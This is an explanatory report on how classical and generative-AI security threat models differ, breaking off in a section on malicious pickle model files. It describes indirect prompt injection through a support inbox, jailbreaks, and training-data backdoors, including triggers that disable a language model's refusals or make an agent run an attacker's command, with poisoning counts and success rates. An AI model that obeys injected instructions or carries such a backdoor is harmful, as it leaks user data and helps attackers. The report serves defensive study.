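# Classical machine-learning security and generative-AI security: how the two threat models differ and where they meet

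## The attacks, and five questions for comparing them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and how to withstand them. Its older branch, classical machine-learning security, concerns models with one narrow task, such as filtering spam from email or recognising road signs in camera images. The newer branch, generative-AI security, concerns models that produce open-ended text or other content, together with the applications and agents that companies build on them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the older kind of system predictive AI and says it still dominated industrial use at the time.

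Both branches use a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and timing, and of who or what needs protection. Much of the difference between their threat models comes from how people build and use classical and generative models.

### Making and using a classifier

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. To make a spam filter, developers collect emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate and run a training algorithm over them. The algorithm compares the model's output for each email with the correct label, computes a number called the loss that grows as the outputs get worse, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) to reduce the loss. The developers then test the model on emails it did not train on and deploy it to label new, unlabelled emails.

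An attacker can interfere with a model before or after deployment. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data to change what the model learns. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen pattern or phrase, the trigger, appears in an input. An attacker who plants a backdoor this way must act twice, first on the training data and later on the input. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker alters at time of use, without touching the training, so that the model gives a wrong output. This attack is also called evasion. The altered input must still serve the attacker's purpose. A spam message must still be readable, and, as Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, malicious code must still work after its author has disguised it.

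Training and use overlap when a deployed model keeps learning. Anyone who can send email can try to poison a spam classifier that learns from incoming mail, without breaking into the system. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison Google's spam classifier so that later malicious mail would get through.

### Making and using a language model

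A language model is first pre-trained on an enormous body of text, from which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the right answer. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model of 520 billion parameters efficiently takes 11 trillion tokens. Developers therefore scrape text from a wide range of sources, far more than any team could read.

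The resulting model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning makes it more useful by training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen data. Typically, people write ideal answers for the model to imitate, other people compare answers and say which they prefer, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards the preferred kind. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from fine-tuning. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that each training stage may be open to its own poisoning attacks, but that a later stage can overwrite poison from an earlier one.

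Next the developer packages the model as a model artifact, a file or set of files containing the weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the configuration and any bundled code. Some developers keep the artifact private and sell access over the internet. Others publish it, so anyone can download, modify and republish it. The package also includes the chat template, a small and easily overlooked program that turns a conversation into the token sequence the model expects, with markers where each speaker's turn begins.

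Packaging creates an opening for a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker compromises a component (data, model, library or tool) before it reaches the party that uses it. It also makes model integrity worth checking. Model integrity means that an artifact is unchanged since its maker released it, though a model that meets this condition can still behave badly.

The last stage is the application, for which a company writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Many applications also fetch relevant documents when a question arrives and add them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Others connect the model's output to tools that search the web, query a database or send an email. An agent uses tools in a loop, and the result of each action goes back into the model.

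The system prompt, the user's question, the retrieved documents and the tool results all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these applications' security weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. The template's markers label the parts, and fine-tuning can teach a model to give some parts more weight, but neither enforces a boundary the way an operating system keeps one program out of another's memory.

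### The five questions

A single company can collect the data for a spam filter, train it and run it. In generative AI, different organisations often do each of those jobs, and yet another builds the application. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, divide the chain into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, and treat each stage as a security boundary. They add that a word like "poisoning" is not enough on its own, because an attacker might poison training data, a document store or the description of a tool. Five questions pin a case down better than its name does:

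1. Who attacks?
2. What can they change?
3. At what stage?
4. Who is harmed?
5. Where can a defence act?

Classical threat models cover most of the first three questions. Biggio and Roli, for example, build theirs from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The fourth question is usually easy to answer for a spam filter, because its operator and users want the same thing and the spammer is an outsider. With a language model, the user may be the attacker, the victim or a bystander.

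The fifth question is included because the party with the most to lose may have no control over where the attack enters. A proposed defence also has to survive an adaptive attack, which is designed by someone who knows the defence. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of inventors testing their published defences against weak attackers, and stronger attacks then breaking them.

### One assistant, four attackers

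Suppose a company that sells heating boilers wants an assistant for its customers and support staff. It downloads a model from a public site, writes a system prompt, and connects the model to product manuals, customer records and the support inbox. Staff can also use the assistant to send email. Four people might attack it.

| Who attacks | What they can change | At what stage | Who is harmed | Where a defence can act |
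|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poisoner of web data | Pages that end up in a training set | Pre-training, long before the company downloads anything | The company, its customers and everyone else who uses the model | Mostly with the model's developer, who selects and checks the data |
| A republisher of the model file | Weights, chat template or bundled code | Distribution | The company and its customers | At the hosting site, and at the company's own download |
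| A user who wants forbidden output | Their own messages | Use | People outside the conversation, and the company's reputation | Refusal training by the developer; filters and usage limits at the company |
| A stranger who sends an email | The text of that email | Use | Usually the employee who asked for help, and the customers whose data the assistant can reach | The company's limits on what the assistant may read and do |

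The poisoner may never have heard of the boiler company. Publishers of large datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker might buy some of the listed domains and change their content. They suggest that the publisher supply a cryptographic hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes when the content changes, and that the downloader check it. Only whoever assembles the training set can make that check. The boiler company receives a genuine model file that will pass any integrity test, even though the bad behaviour is already in the model. Fine-tuning the model itself might remove the behaviour, but the same taxonomy cites research in which backdoors in pre-trained models persisted through fine-tuning and additional safety training.

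The republisher starts from a sound model, changes something in the package and uploads it under a plausible name. An integrity check does help here if the company checks the file against a hash or signature from the original developer. A hash from the republisher's page would match the altered file, so it wouldn't reveal the change.

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a customer might try different wordings in the chat window to get instructions for making a weapon. The user is the attacker, and the harm, if there is any, falls on someone else. Jailbreaks are difficult to score because it is not always clear whether an answer is harmful. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached. For a spam filter, that means counting the spam that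 got through. Rando and colleagues object that "harmful" has no formal definition for jailbreaks, so researchers commonly have another language model judge the answers, and many set-ups count any answer short of a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless.

The stranger emails the support inbox instead of using the chat window, and the message contains instructions. Later an employee asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail, and the application adds the stranger's message to the model's input. The model may then follow the instructions as though the company had written them, look up a customer's record and send it to an outside address. This is prompt injection, meaning attacker-controlled text that a model or application treats as instructions. It is indirect when, as here, the text arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or web page. The employee, who is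 the user, did nothing wrong and is usually the victim, though a stranger could also target the company itself, for instance by getting the assistant to promise a refund.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the email attack, so the two call for different defences. Against jailbreaks, the company can limit queries, watch for abuse and ban accounts. Against the email, a ban would punish the victim, whose account carried out the suspicious action. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with authority that an outsider can manipulate into using it for the outsider's benefit. If that is right, the company should plan for some injected text getting through and restrict what the model can then do, perhaps by having a person approve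 outgoing mail. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly point out that text that is harmless in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

### From spam filters to prompts, 2004 to 2022

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to a spam email could get it past a linear classifier without making it much harder to read. Spammers misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. (Vassilev and colleagues find a forerunner in theoretical work by Kearns and Li from 1988.)

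Attacks on image classifiers came next. In 2013 and 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a deep neural network misclassify a picture. Biggio and another group independently reached a similar method in 2013. The image results drew many researchers into the field, and by 2017 Biggio and Roli were complaining that many newcomers dated the field to 2014 and were rediscovering known phenomena.

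Backdoored neural networks followed in 2017, and they too were first demonstrated on images. Researchers trained classifiers that performed normally on ordinary pictures but misclassified pictures containing a trigger.

Software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which text submitted to OpenAI's GPT-3 for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) described this as a security problem, because companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. The name comes from SQL injection, in which text from a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models,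 but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

### Where writers draw the line between jailbreak and prompt injection

People soon confused the two terms, and Willison (2024) complained that they kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. According to *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a web page that preserves his wording, he counts an attack as prompt injection only if it exploits the way untrusted text is joined to an application developer's trusted prompt. He uses "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety filters in the model itself.

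Other sources define the relationship between jailbreaking and prompt injection differently. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection". The trade publication SC Media reports that OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and distinguished direct from indirect injection more clearly by 2025. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues classify jailbreaks as attacks by the system's primary user and indirect injections as attacks by a third party.

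In this report, as in the boiler company's case, "jailbreak" means a user's attempt to get refused output, and "prompt injection" means attacker-controlled text that a system treats as instructions. The broader usage reflects a real similarity, since in both attacks text gets a model to set aside other instructions or training. But it groups the customer who wants weapon instructions with the employee attacked through her inbox, although the first is an attacker and the second a victim. Jailbreaks and prompt injections can still overlap. A user's message can override a company's system prompt to obtain refused output, and a stranger's email can use a jailbreaker's wording to get past a model's refusals.

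## Backdoors planted in training: a traffic-sign classifier and a language model

A backdoor has the same structure in an image classifier and a language model, but the attacker's control over training can differ greatly. The attacker runs the entire training process in the best-known classical experiment, from 2017, while in its closest language-model counterpart, from 2025, the attacker only adds a few hundred documents to text that other people collect and train on.

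### BadNets and the untrusted trainer

Training a deep neural network in 2017 could take weeks on many processors, so users often paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a network that someone else had trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked how a dishonest supplier could exploit this. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding a trojan in a neural network earlier, in 2013, but other histories of the subject, including the one in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), begin with BadNets.

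In the outsourced-training threat model, the user sends the trainer labelled images and an architecture (the number and kind of the network's layers), and the trainer sends back weights. The user accepts the network only if it reaches a target accuracy on a validation set of labelled images that the trainer never sees. The trainer can do almost anything to produce the weights, such as adding training images, changing labels, altering the settings of the learning algorithm or writing the weights by hand, but cannot change the architecture because the user specified it.

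Write $F_{\Theta}$ for the network with weights $\Theta$, $\Theta^*$ for the weights an honest trainer would return, and $\Theta^{adv}$ for the attacker's. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be accuracy and $a^*$ the user's target. The function $\mathcal{P}(x)$ equals 1 if image $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and $l(x)$ is the label the attacker has chosen. A backdoor must meet two conditions:

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{adv}}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

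$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } \mathcal{P}(x)=1:\quad \arg\max F_{\Theta^{adv}}(x) = l(x) \neq \arg\max F_{\Theta^*}(x)$$

The first condition means the network passes the user's test. The second means every image with the trigger gets the attacker's label, which differs from the one a network without the backdoor would give. Real backdoors usually, but not always, meet the second condition, so researchers report an attack success rate.

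A backdoored network has to classify the sign and also detect a trigger that overrides the normal result. Two separate networks could do this, with a final layer combining their outputs, but the attacker can't change the architecture, so a single network has to learn both tasks. Gu and colleagues achieved this by poisoning the training set. They copied some of the images, added the trigger, gave the copies the wrong label and trained as usual. On handwritten digits, one bright pixel in the corner was enough. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the poisoned images, and in the attacks that turned one digit into another, at least 99.9% of the digits with the trigger got the attacker's label.

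The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 images of American road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note, placed on the lower part of the sign.

| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker that it labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
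| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Backdoored, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A user who looked only at average accuracy would probably accept all three backdoored networks. But accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points in the bomb network, and a user who tested each class separately might have questioned the drop. The attack also worked in the physical world at least once. Gu and colleagues put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

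They also tested a harder case, in which the user downloads the American network and retrains it for Swedish signs, which come in five classes. This is called transfer learning, and it usually keeps the early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and retrains only the last few. The attacker has no part in the retraining and can no longer choose the output, because the labels have changed. The most the attacker can do is reduce accuracy whenever the sticker appears.

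That drop did occur. Retraining weakened the backdoor a good deal but did not remove it. The Swedish network built on a backdoored American one scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, while a Swedish network built on a clean American one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Certain neurons in the last layer kept from the American network fired only when the sticker was present, even after retraining. The attacker could restore some of the backdoor's strength by multiplying the weights into those neurons by 20 before releasing the American network. This lowered accuracy to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract refers to this strengthened version.

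### What classical defences assume

Most later defences rely on some combination of three facts: a sign classifier has few labels, its trigger is small and fixed, and the defender has some clean labelled images to test with.

In trigger reconstruction, the defender searches, for each label, for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label to every clean image. A classifier with three classes of sign therefore needs three searches. In a network without a backdoor, the change should be fairly large for every label. If a tiny patch is enough to make the network classify every image as a speed-limit sign, the network probably has a backdoor, and the patch is a rough copy of the trigger.

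Pruning may remove a backdoor if some neurons fire only for the trigger. A defender runs clean images through the network, removes the neurons that stay inactive and retrains briefly to repair any damage. In 2018, two of the three BadNets researchers and a colleague published a method that combines pruning with fine-tuning. Spectral methods search the training data for mislabelled images, which tend to leave a statistical trace in the network's internal activity. These methods are of little use to the BadNets customer, who never sees the images that the trainer added.

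All of these methods can fail against an attacker who plans for them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no feasible search can find the backdoor. Its example is a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The trainer keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. "Undetectable" means that no algorithm that runs in a feasible amount of time can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. The proofs rest on the kind of cryptographic assumptions that secure communication already relies on.

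The two main results differ in how much the inspector can see. In the first, the inspector can only feed inputs to the classifier and read its answers. The construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Roughly, the backdoored classifier checks whether the input carries a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored and honest versions disagree. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help, because a signature for one input isn't valid for another. The construction works for any classifier.

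In the second result, the inspector gets everything, including the weights and training data, and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. This result is much stronger than the first, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of standard (ReLU) units. The trainer runs the normal algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from.

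The theorem shows that a customer who distrusts the trainer can't treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor. It doesn't show that all backdoors are undetectable, and it doesn't cover modern deep networks, including language models, when the inspector can read the weights. It also concerns a malicious trainer, not someone who slips a few bad examples into a dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the data would probably leave traces.

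They therefore looked at remedies that don't depend on detecting the backdoor. A trainer could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, and it only helps if the customer knows which algorithm to ask for. The customer could train the model a little further, but the signature backdoor survives that. The customer could also add random noise to each input and average the answers, which stops small triggers from working, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger.

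### From a share of the data to a number of documents

Language-model developers usually train their own models, so they have less reason to worry about a dishonest trainer than about the data. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that poisoning web-scale datasets is practical. An attacker can buy expired domains, or edit Wikipedia shortly before one of the periodic snapshots that dataset builders download, so that the snapshot contains the edit even if moderators later undo it. They estimated that an attacker might control up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.

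Until 2025, researchers usually measured how much data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack needs 0.1%, for example, the attacker must plant a very large amount of text to poison a large model, because larger models train on more text. Scale would then protect the big developers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage is the right measure.

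They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in separate versions of the dataset, and trained on each version three times, for 72 models in total.

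Each poisoned document began with some ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. This trained the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To measure the effect, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, so gibberish scores high. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50, because at that point the text was visibly degraded.

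The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the rise was above 200 by the end of training. The 13B model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600M model, but this made no clear difference.

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so the whole attack takes

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

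of the 13B model's training data. In the 600M model, the same documents made up 0.0035%. For comparison, 0.1% of the larger dataset would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length. Writing 250 web pages is a weekend's work for one person. Getting all of them past a developer's filters and into the dataset is a separate problem, and the experiment put them there by hand.

Souly and colleagues then varied the conditions on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that switched the output from English to German. At poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. A real attacker's documents would be scattered across training batches, but when the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it has to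 go through a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

The experiments included no models above 13 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may behave differently. The pretraining payload was gibberish, which is easy to measure but not very useful to most attackers. The researchers chose it because a freshly pretrained model has no refusals for a trigger to switch off, so a jailbreak backdoor can't be scored until after the later stages of training. The number 250 therefore applies to this particular behaviour, and a more complicated one may need a larger number.

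The backdoors also faded slowly when Pythia trained on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, at a pace that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. A short round of simulated alignment, with German questions answered in English, brought their success rate close to zero. The test favoured the defender, because that round targeted exactly the planted behaviour.

### A trigger that switches off refusals

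The classical attack and the newer field meet most directly in the fine-tuning experiment. The idea goes back to Rando and Tramèr, who in 2023 poisoned the human preference data used for fine-tuning. Their trigger acted as a universal jailbreak, making the model comply with harmful requests that contained it.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor of this type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Their training set contained harmless questions with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a harmful request was followed by the trigger and an answer that complied. They always included as many refusals as poisoned examples. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples again largely determined whether the attack worked.

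One of these models, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all of them without the trigger, and behaved normally 93% of the time when given a similar but wrong phrase. It meets both of BadNets' conditions, since it passes the test a buyer would run and does what the attacker wants when the phrase appears. The BadNets trigger produces a label the attacker wants, while this one lets the model answer whatever request comes with it.

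The triggered request is also a jailbreak, but one whose weakness the attacker planted in advance. An ordinary jailbreaker has to search for wording that works, and developers can train against that wording once they know it.

Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and got the same pattern, although the refusal backdoor needed more poisoned examples there. For the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a curve fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so it is nearly constant, though they warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

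The order of the fine-tuning data affected the backdoor more than the proportion that was poisoned. If all the poisoned examples came first and enough clean data followed, the backdoor nearly disappeared. It is also less clear how an outsider would get examples into a private fine-tuning set than into data collected from the web. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who write the examples, but say there is little research on this.

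### What the 2026 experiments add

The biggest question the 2025 work left open was whether a backdoor planted in pretraining could survive everything a developer does afterwards and still do something harmful. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data for instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that gives the attacker control of the machine.

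The backdoor survived. When the trigger was ordinary text that would occur naturally on the victim's computer, the 4B agent issued the command for 92.7% of test requests. A request counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so this figure is not the chance that a single run goes wrong. The smaller models reached 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, the 4B figure was only 10.5%. Requests without a trigger set off the backdoor in at most 0.06% of samples, and the poisoned models scored about the same as unpoisoned ones on standard tests.

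The success rate was low right after pretraining. It jumped during instruction tuning, once the model had learned the conversation format, even though this stage was clean and should have helped. A developer who checks only the pretrained model could therefore miss the backdoor.

This does not replicate the near-constant number, because all three models trained on the same amount of text at fixed rates of poison. At the lowest rate, one token in 200,000, the 4B model still had a success rate above zero. That rate amounts to about 500,000 poisoned tokens, similar to the 420,000 in the earlier experiment, but the behaviour was different and the effect was much weaker.

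Evidence on how model size and later training affect poisoning is mixed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisoning through public comments that favour one entity over another, with no trigger. After instruction tuning, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the shift, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. These findings could both be right, because clean data often contradicts a general lean in opinion but rarely contradicts a rule tied to a rare condition, so later training may remove the lean more easily. This explanation is a guess, and nobody has run both attacks on the same models.

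Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user with a particular name. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists made for users with other names to the fine-tuning data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the original user's name, and not otherwise.

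They explain this with a simple regression. Let $a$ be the part of the behaviour that the model ties to the task (continuing a list) and $b$ the part it ties to the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so poisoned data determines only the sum $a + b$, and the model tends to attribute all of the behaviour to the task. Clean examples contain the task but neither the trigger nor the behaviour, so training on them pushes $a$ towards zero and leaves $b$ to account for the behaviour.

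The same thing happened in a classifier much like the one in BadNets. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them 7, and trained a network on them along with correctly labelled images of the other digits. The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. After they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, this rose to 60.5%.

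This is consistent with the near-constant number. The attack still needed a minimum amount of poison, however much clean data was added, and Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets always included matching refusals, which supply this kind of contrast. But it counts against the common assumption that diluting poison with clean data can't make an attack worse. It also makes training a test model on a single batch of data an unreliable way to vet that batch, because the batch can look harmless until it is combined with the rest of the dataset.

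A backdoor needs only enough examples to teach the model one rule, but the percentage of corrupted data still matters to an attacker who wants to make the model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text as the share of corrupted tokens $\varepsilon$ grows. They found that this damage $\Delta$ roughly follows a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$.

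### Why label-based defences do not carry over

Trigger reconstruction goes through the labels one at a time, but a language model has no list of labels. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token replies, and the interesting behaviours (complying with a harmful request, writing insecure code, praising a company) each correspond to a vast number of texts. Rando and colleagues also argue that a classical attacker ties a trigger to a label, whereas the behaviours that people plant in generative models are fuzzy and hard to specify, so a defender can't list them in advance.

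A language-model backdoor also doesn't need a small fixed trigger. *Lethe* (2025) sorts triggers into single fixed phrases, sets of phrases that must all be present, and conditions with no special words, such as a topic or a sentence structure. Even a fixed phrase may not be the only trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers, which is hard to reconcile with the 93% that Souly and colleagues measured for near-miss phrases. Whether other words work presumably depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

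No clean test set can represent everything people ask a language model. Comparing the model with one trained without the poisoned data is also impractical for leading models, because a single training run can cost millions of dollars, according to Rando and colleagues.

Classical methods could apply again when a language model has only two possible outputs. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) restricted two language models to the labels benign and malicious and had them sort computer security alerts. After training on poisoned data, both models dismissed every malicious alert from one named user. However, the evidence for a backdoor is thin. Both poisoned models scored 82.7% on ordinary alerts, while labeling every alert benign would have scored about 85% on their mix of data. Without a separate score for malicious alerts from other users,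 it's hard to tell whether the models dismissed that user's alerts specifically or dismissed nearly everything. One of the two models dismissed 71% of that user's malicious alerts even after training on clean data.

### Detection in language models in 2026

*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, shows how the classical search can fail on text. The defender has the weights but not the training data, like anyone who downloads an open model. Three gradient-based methods never found the trigger. They found generic jailbreak suffixes instead, which get the model to comply but have nothing to do with the backdoor. An abnormally small patch that changes every answer of a sign classifier suggests a backdoor, but language models have inputs that switch off refusals whether or not anyone planted one, so finding such an input is weak evidence of a backdoor. Ranking candidate strings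 by how well they worked did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but this works only if the true trigger is among the candidates.

Language models memorise some of their training text, so one way to find candidate triggers is to sample text from the suspect model. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, picks out strings that recur in the samples and tests which of them change the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones, at sizes up to 14 billion parameters. This is a good result for fixed trigger phrases, but the method is much less useful when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a model whose trigger was a way of talking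 about a particular series of novels, and only one of 512 samples was related to it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. Khilar then tested an adaptive attack by training eight models with a penalty for being readable in this way. In each model, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights but no longer in the overall ranking, and Khilar doesn't fix this failure. A method that reads only the weights would also miss a backdoor in the chat template, because such a backdoor doesn't change the weights.

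Other methods look for the trigger's effects instead of the trigger itself. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes internal features that separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some of those features did not control the behaviour, so switching them off would not disable the backdoor. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) covers models in which the poison affects one task. Its method identified the right task in 53 to 56 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run. It did worst on models with the smallest amount of poison, identifying the right task in about a third of them. These models matter most if a small fixed number of documents is enough for a real attack.

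None of this gives a company a reliable test for a downloaded model. The successes are mostly on small models with a fixed phrase as the trigger, but they are still useful because that kind of backdoor is the easiest to plant.

### The five questions for both cases

| | BadNets | Poisoned language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | A training service, or the publisher of a pretrained network | Anyone who can get text into the training data: a web author for pretraining, perhaps a contractor for fine-tuning |
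| What can they change? | Images, labels, training settings and weights, and later the sign itself | A few hundred documents or examples, and later a prompt or something the model reads |
| At what stage? | Training, then use | Pretraining or fine-tuning, then use |
| Who is harmed? | The customer, and people on the road | The developer and its users; if the trigger switches off refusals, whoever the forbidden answer helps to hurt |
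| Where can a defence act? | In the choice of trainer, in proof of how the training ran, and in tests of the delivered network | In data selection, clean training afterwards, scans of the finished model, and limits on what an agent may do |

The user of the model is in the weakest position in both cases, and checking the file's signature wouldn't help. The developer of a language model can at least search its own training data for the poison, which the BadNets customer can't do, but it has to find 250 documents among many millions without knowing what they look like.

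## Malicious model files on public model hubs

A malicious model file can do harm before the model produces any output, because opening some kinds of file runs code on the user's computer. A backdoored model, by contrast, does its harm through its outputs. The model in a malicious file may or may not work, since an attacker who wants control of the computer doesn't need its predictions.

Most known cases come from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for sharing models. The hub held about 2.1 million models in January 2026, and anyone with an account can upload more. In early 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models on the hub containing harmful code. JFrog sells security tools for software supply chains and scans new uploads to the hub several times a day.

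One of these models, from an account called baller423, opened a reverse shell when loaded, which is a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands. (The "backdoor" in the article's title means this kind of remote access, not a trigger learned in training.) The connection went to an address on a South Korean research network. A model with nearly the same code, from another account, came with a warning not to download it, so JFrog suspected that researchers had made both. Its team connected a decoy machine full of fake secrets to the attacker's server, and the connection dropped after a day without any commands. According to the article, most payloads on the hub that look malicious are researchers' tests, some as harmless as opening the calculator. The count of 100 excludes false positives, but the baller423 case suggests that it may still include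 some experiments.

### How opening a file can run code

A trained model consists mostly of large arrays of numbers, which a Python program keeps inside objects. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains a sequence of instructions that the loading program follows to rebuild the object. Some objects can't be rebuilt from values alone, so the instructions can also name a function for the program to call and the arguments to pass to it.

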